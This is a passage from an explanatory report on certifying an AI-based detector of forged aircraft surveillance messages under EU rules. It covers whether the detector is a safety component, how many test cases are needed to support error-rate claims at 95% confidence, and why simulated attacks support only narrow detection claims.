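Automatic removal most clearly makes the detector a safety component in any ordinary sense, whatever its developer intended, because a mistake could hide a real aircraft.

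The most uncertain case is a warning on the controller's display. Cooley says the 2026 changes narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI functions that only assist users don't automatically face high-risk duties if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A developer could point out that the controller still sees every aircraft and makes every decision. An authority could answer that controllers will start to trust tracks without a warning, so a missed attack could contribute to a collision. The authority has the better argument if any procedure requires controllers to act on the warning. Until EASA decides, a provider would be wise to prepare the evidence needed for a safety component before showing controllers any warnings.

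### How many trials a claim needs

EASA wants developers to support their performance claims with numbers. The 3 ÷ n rule used earlier gives a quick estimate of the testing required, and it comes from a short calculation. Suppose the developers want to show that an error rate is below p. If the true rate were exactly p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

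n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a false-alarm rate below 0.00001, roughly Axelsson's target, n is about 300,000 harmless cases. For a detection rate above 99%, the error is a missed attack and p is 0.01, so n is 299 attacks. Each error in the test raises the number:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-alarm rate below 0.00001 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
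| Detection rate above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Detection rate above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Detection rate above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developers must choose the test size in advance. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

#### Harmless traffic

The larger number, 300,000 windows, is easier to reach. In the earlier example, an average American en route centre would supply about 28,000 windows a day, so this would take 11 days. At the target rate, the whole country would still have about six false alarms a day.

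However, the 14 windows from one flight are not really independent, because they share an aircraft and a transponder. If a faulty transponder affected all 14 in the same way, the developers would need up to 14 times as many windows, or about 150 days of traffic from that centre. That would still miss part of the year's weather and schedules.

A low false-alarm rate takes far longer to prove for rare conditions. For example, a detector meant to recognise only forged messages should not raise an alarm when an aircraft's satellite navigation is spoofed. In the region next to a conflict zone that CANSO described, controllers reported 799 cases of spoofing in 2024. If each case affected one aircraft for an hour, there would have been about 5,600 windows that year. At that rate, proving a false-alarm rate below 0.00001 during spoofing would take more than 50 years. The provider could accept a weaker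 claim for such periods, or have the detector mark its output as unreliable when interference begins.

#### Attacks

Recorded traffic can't supply 299 attacks on a surveillance system, so developers have to make them. A replay tool could run 299 forged flights overnight, but if one program produced them all by adding 82 feet to every report, they would amount to one attack repeated 299 times. Changing the callsigns or starting times wouldn't make them meaningfully independent.

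Even a varied set supports a claim only about the kinds of attack that the developers or the red team thought of. Suppose a detector finds 99% of those, but one real attack in ten is of another kind, of which it finds only 2.2%, the random forest's result for one omitted category in the gas pipeline experiment. Its overall detection rate would be

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.022 ≈ 0.89

An attacker who discovered the weakness would use that kind of attack every time, and the rate would fall to 2.2%. The confidence calculation doesn't cover this case because it is valid only if future attacks come from the same mixture as the tests.

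Developers could make a separate claim for each kind of attack. To be 95% confident that all nine claims hold for the nine kinds in Ahmed's dataset, they would need the detector to catch 517 out of 517 attacks of each kind, or 4,653 in total. Computers can easily run that many, but designing enough genuinely different attacks would take much longer.

An honest applicant would therefore state which attacks the detection rate covers, because no number of simulated flights could prove that a system detects above 99% of all attacks. An authority could test a narrower claim, such as detecting above 99% of forged aircraft that change altitude gradually within a specified operating domain.
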